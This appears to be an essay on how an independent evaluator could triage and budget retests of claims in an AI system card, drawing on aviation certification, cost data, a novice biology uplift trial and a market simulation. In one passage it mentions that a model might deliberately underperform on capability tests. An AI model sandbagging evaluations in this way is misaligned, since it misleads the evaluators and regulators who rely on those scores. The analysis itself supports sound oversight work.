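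The ranking depends heavily on the guesses about harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory biology. If an evaluator gave the biology claim 1,000 harm points instead of 100 because of that forecast, the claim would move to first place, with a score of 30.

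Ranking the claims by risk exposed per dollar changes the order again. The factual error claim comes first because retesting it costs almost nothing, even though the retest exposes little risk. An evaluator with $250,000 who follows this order can afford every retest except the biology one, for a total of $242,000.

This result is uncomfortable because the evaluator skips the claim that could do the most harm if it were false. A fixed rule can prevent this by requiring at least a cheap check of any claim whose failure could kill many people, whatever its score. The remaining $8,000 could pay an expert to read the design of the biology tests and a sample of transcripts.

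### If the evaluator has only the public product

The ranking changes if the developer doesn't let the evaluator use the model without its safeguards. The harm and the chance that each claim is false stay the same, but some retests become nearly useless:

| Claim | Chance a retest exposes it | Risk exposed | Rank with full access | Rank with the public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 60% | 9 | 2 | 1 |
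| Misbehavior | 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hacking | 5% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Factual error | 90% | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Biology | 5% | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Coding | 90% | 0.09 | 6 | 6 |

Hacking falls from first place to third, almost level with factual error. An evaluator would do better to attack the safeguards than to spend $100,000 on a hacking test in which the model would refuse most of the tasks.

But this lets a developer push its most doubtful claims down the list by withholding access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal of access against a company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors do. The evaluator would then still spend its money on retests that can find something, but it would report the hacking claim as unsupported instead of leaving it out.

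### Why the aviation matrix stops working

Aviation regulators rank items by novelty, complexity, criticality and the applicant's record. All six claims on the card could count as novel, since they concern a new model, and as complex, since the results take a lot of interpretation. Suppose that an evaluator treats the biology, hacking, misuse and misbehavior claims as critical. The matrix then gives these classes:

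| Developer's record | Coding and factual error | The four critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Low or unknown | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| Medium | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| High | Class 2 | Class 3 |

For a developer with no record, the likelihood of an unnoticed mistake is always high, so every critical claim falls in class 4, which gets the most checking. In the example, retesting all four claims would cost $300,000, and an evaluator with $250,000 can't use the matrix to decide which one to drop.

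The matrix works for aircraft because most of a new airliner is familiar. The CAA does no checking when an applicant reuses an identical item from an approved project, and it checks less when the item is very similar. An AI developer can reuse a test, but the model being tested is new, and small changes in training can alter many abilities at once, so few claims would qualify for reduced checks or none.

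In the table, a medium track record doesn't help a developer, and a high one moves all its critical claims to the same lower class. The record becomes more useful if the evaluator rates each field separately, as aviation regulators try to do. A developer whose hacking results have held up in several retests could then get lighter checks on hacking while its biology claims stayed in class 4.

Earning such a rating would take a long time. If an evaluator retests ten of a developer's claims in one field and finds none false, the true share of false claims could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). A developer that releases four models a year, with one hacking claim retested per model, would need two and a half years to complete ten retests. By then it may have replaced its staff, methods and test software.

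Scores for harm and cost, like those above, can distinguish between claims in the same class. The CAA's guidance describes the factors behind its classes as matters of degree, and lets the regulator raise or lower a class if it records its reasons.

Any solution should include random picks. The evaluator could reserve part of its budget to retest a claim drawn by lot after the developer has published the card. This would occasionally catch a false claim that looked safe because of its scores, such as the one based on the weak hacking test with a result of 20%. It would also make track records fairer, because a record built only from suspicious claims makes a developer look worse than it is.

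### What retests cost

The costs in the example are invented, but some real ones are available. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading models through standard tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many more tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of whole audits but call their estimates very uncertain.

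| Check | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 coding tasks, one pass | $715–$935 | – |
| Replicating 20 AI research papers, one pass | About $9,500 | 12 hours of computing per paper |
| Nine agent tests on nine models, one pass each | About $40,000 | – |
| The same tests, eight passes each | About $320,000 | – |
| Audit at the lowest assurance level | $300,000–$600,000 | A few weeks to a few months |
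| Audit at the next level | $1 million or more | Several months |

The coding claim is cheap to check by these standards, although *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the same coding test cost thousands of dollars for some models. Repeated passes cost more but can change the result a lot. On one customer-service test, an agent's score fell from 60% in a single pass to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row, and the lower score is more relevant to a customer who needs a reliable agent.

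Dangerous abilities cost more to check because the evaluator has to give the model a large token budget for each attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the price Hugging Face gives for input to one expensive Anthropic model, an attempt with the AI Security Institute's top budget of 100 million tokens costs $1,500 before any discounts. One attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $150,000. A budget of 10 million tokens per attempt would cut the total to $15,000, but this kind of weak test could have made the original score misleadingly low.

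Shi and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping some runs early. They trained software on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a run would succeed, and stopped the run once the prediction was certain enough. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed the agents' scores by only one or two percentage points on average. For a claim about coding, the saving is worth that small change in scores. Stopping early is riskier for a claim about hacking, because evaluators especially need to see when a model succeeds in an unusual way after a long struggle, and software trained on weaker models' runs might stop such a run too soon.

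An evaluator could also delay a retest until it costs less. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, but any given capability soon becomes much cheaper to use. It becomes cheaper for attackers too, so they may cause harm before the retest.

### The novice biology trial

Some claims would cost too much to retest fully before each release. The best example is the claim that a model doesn't help novices do dangerous biology. The most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them the model and compare the two groups' success rates.

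In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Without being taught the methods, participants worked on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

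The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The participants spent roughly 22,600 hours on it, so paying them $20 an hour, for example, would cost about $450,000 before laboratory costs. During the trial, they gained access to two newly released models, one just four days before the end. The paper appeared about six months later. A developer that had to wait for such a trial could easily have a newer model ready before the results for the old one arrived.

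Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

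Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI may have had no effect, but it probably didn't make success five times as likely. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, draws a similar conclusion in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more practice with AI could increase its effect.

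The trial still helps evaluators interpret cheaper tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Participants in the trial could use o3, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A high score on written questions can therefore overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. A low score is more reassuring, provided the evaluator tried hard to get a high score and the model didn't deliberately underperform.

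Several partial checks fit into the weeks before a release:

- The evaluator can rerun the written tests on a version of the model without safeguards. This costs little, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with the answers.
- It can test novices at a computer instead of in a laboratory, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did. That includes people's difficulty in using the model but leaves out the manual skills.
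- It can have biologists review whether the developer's tests cover the steps that usually defeat novices. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a review like this can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests.

Laboratory trials could then run on their own schedule, perhaps once a year. If a new model does about as well on the cheaper tests as the last model that went through a trial, that trial's result is still some evidence about the new model. If the new model does much better, the old result no longer supports the claim, and the developer should have to say so.

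### A simulated market for AI tests

Evaluators also want to know how developers would respond to more outside testing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. In some versions, language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and investors. Each run covered 40 simulated months.

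The main experiment compared public tests with private ones, whose questions and exact scoring the developers couldn't see. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served customers. Keeping the tests private shrank the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. On one of those three, a test of medical reasoning, the private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning. The simulated developers had invested heavily in general reasoning, so scores rose although the models served customers no better.

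If real tests behave this way, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a retest with secret questions is better, because those questions may not measure what the claim is about. But the researchers chose how the secret versions differed from the public ones, so the simulation can't show how often this problem occurs in practice.

The simulation provides much less evidence about independent evaluation. When the evaluator sold developers early access to its tests and extra attempts at them, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly in both runs that used language models. Two runs are far too few to rely on, and the effect on market concentration in these runs was the opposite of the effect in a simpler version with fixed rules. The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence that it matters who pays the tester.

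Dave and colleagues did not test mandatory disclosure or outside audits. They describe both as possible future experiments, and they base their argument that such rules help on the history of medicine and aviation. The simulation also leaves out the internal safety tests that developers use to decide on a release, so nothing in it corresponds to the biology and hacking claims on the invented card. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

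### Does triage give false comfort?

A critic could object that partial checking misleads readers, who will assume that an evaluator who checked some claims has vouched for all of them. Experience supports this worry, since health-care providers kept trusting EPA-registered disinfectants after EPA had stopped testing them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) warns that documents covering only a model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers when other companies have built agents on top of it.

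People usually reply that the evaluator should state what it didn't verify. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list in every report the risks and information they excluded and explain why, for example because they ran out of money or the company refused access.

This reply is right, but a list of exclusions at the back of a long report won't help much if people read only the headline. The evaluator's findings should appear next to each claim in the system card. The biology entry on the invented card might read: "Not retested. The evaluator reviewed the test design and 50 transcripts. Nobody has run a laboratory trial of this model."

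Publishing which claims evaluators did not retest could also show developers where they can exaggerate with little risk of being caught. If evaluators skip the biology retest every year, a developer will notice. The random draw reduces this risk, because a claim that was not retested for one card may be retested for the next. Keeping the list secret would be worse, since developers would still know which of their claims nobody had retested, but the public would not.
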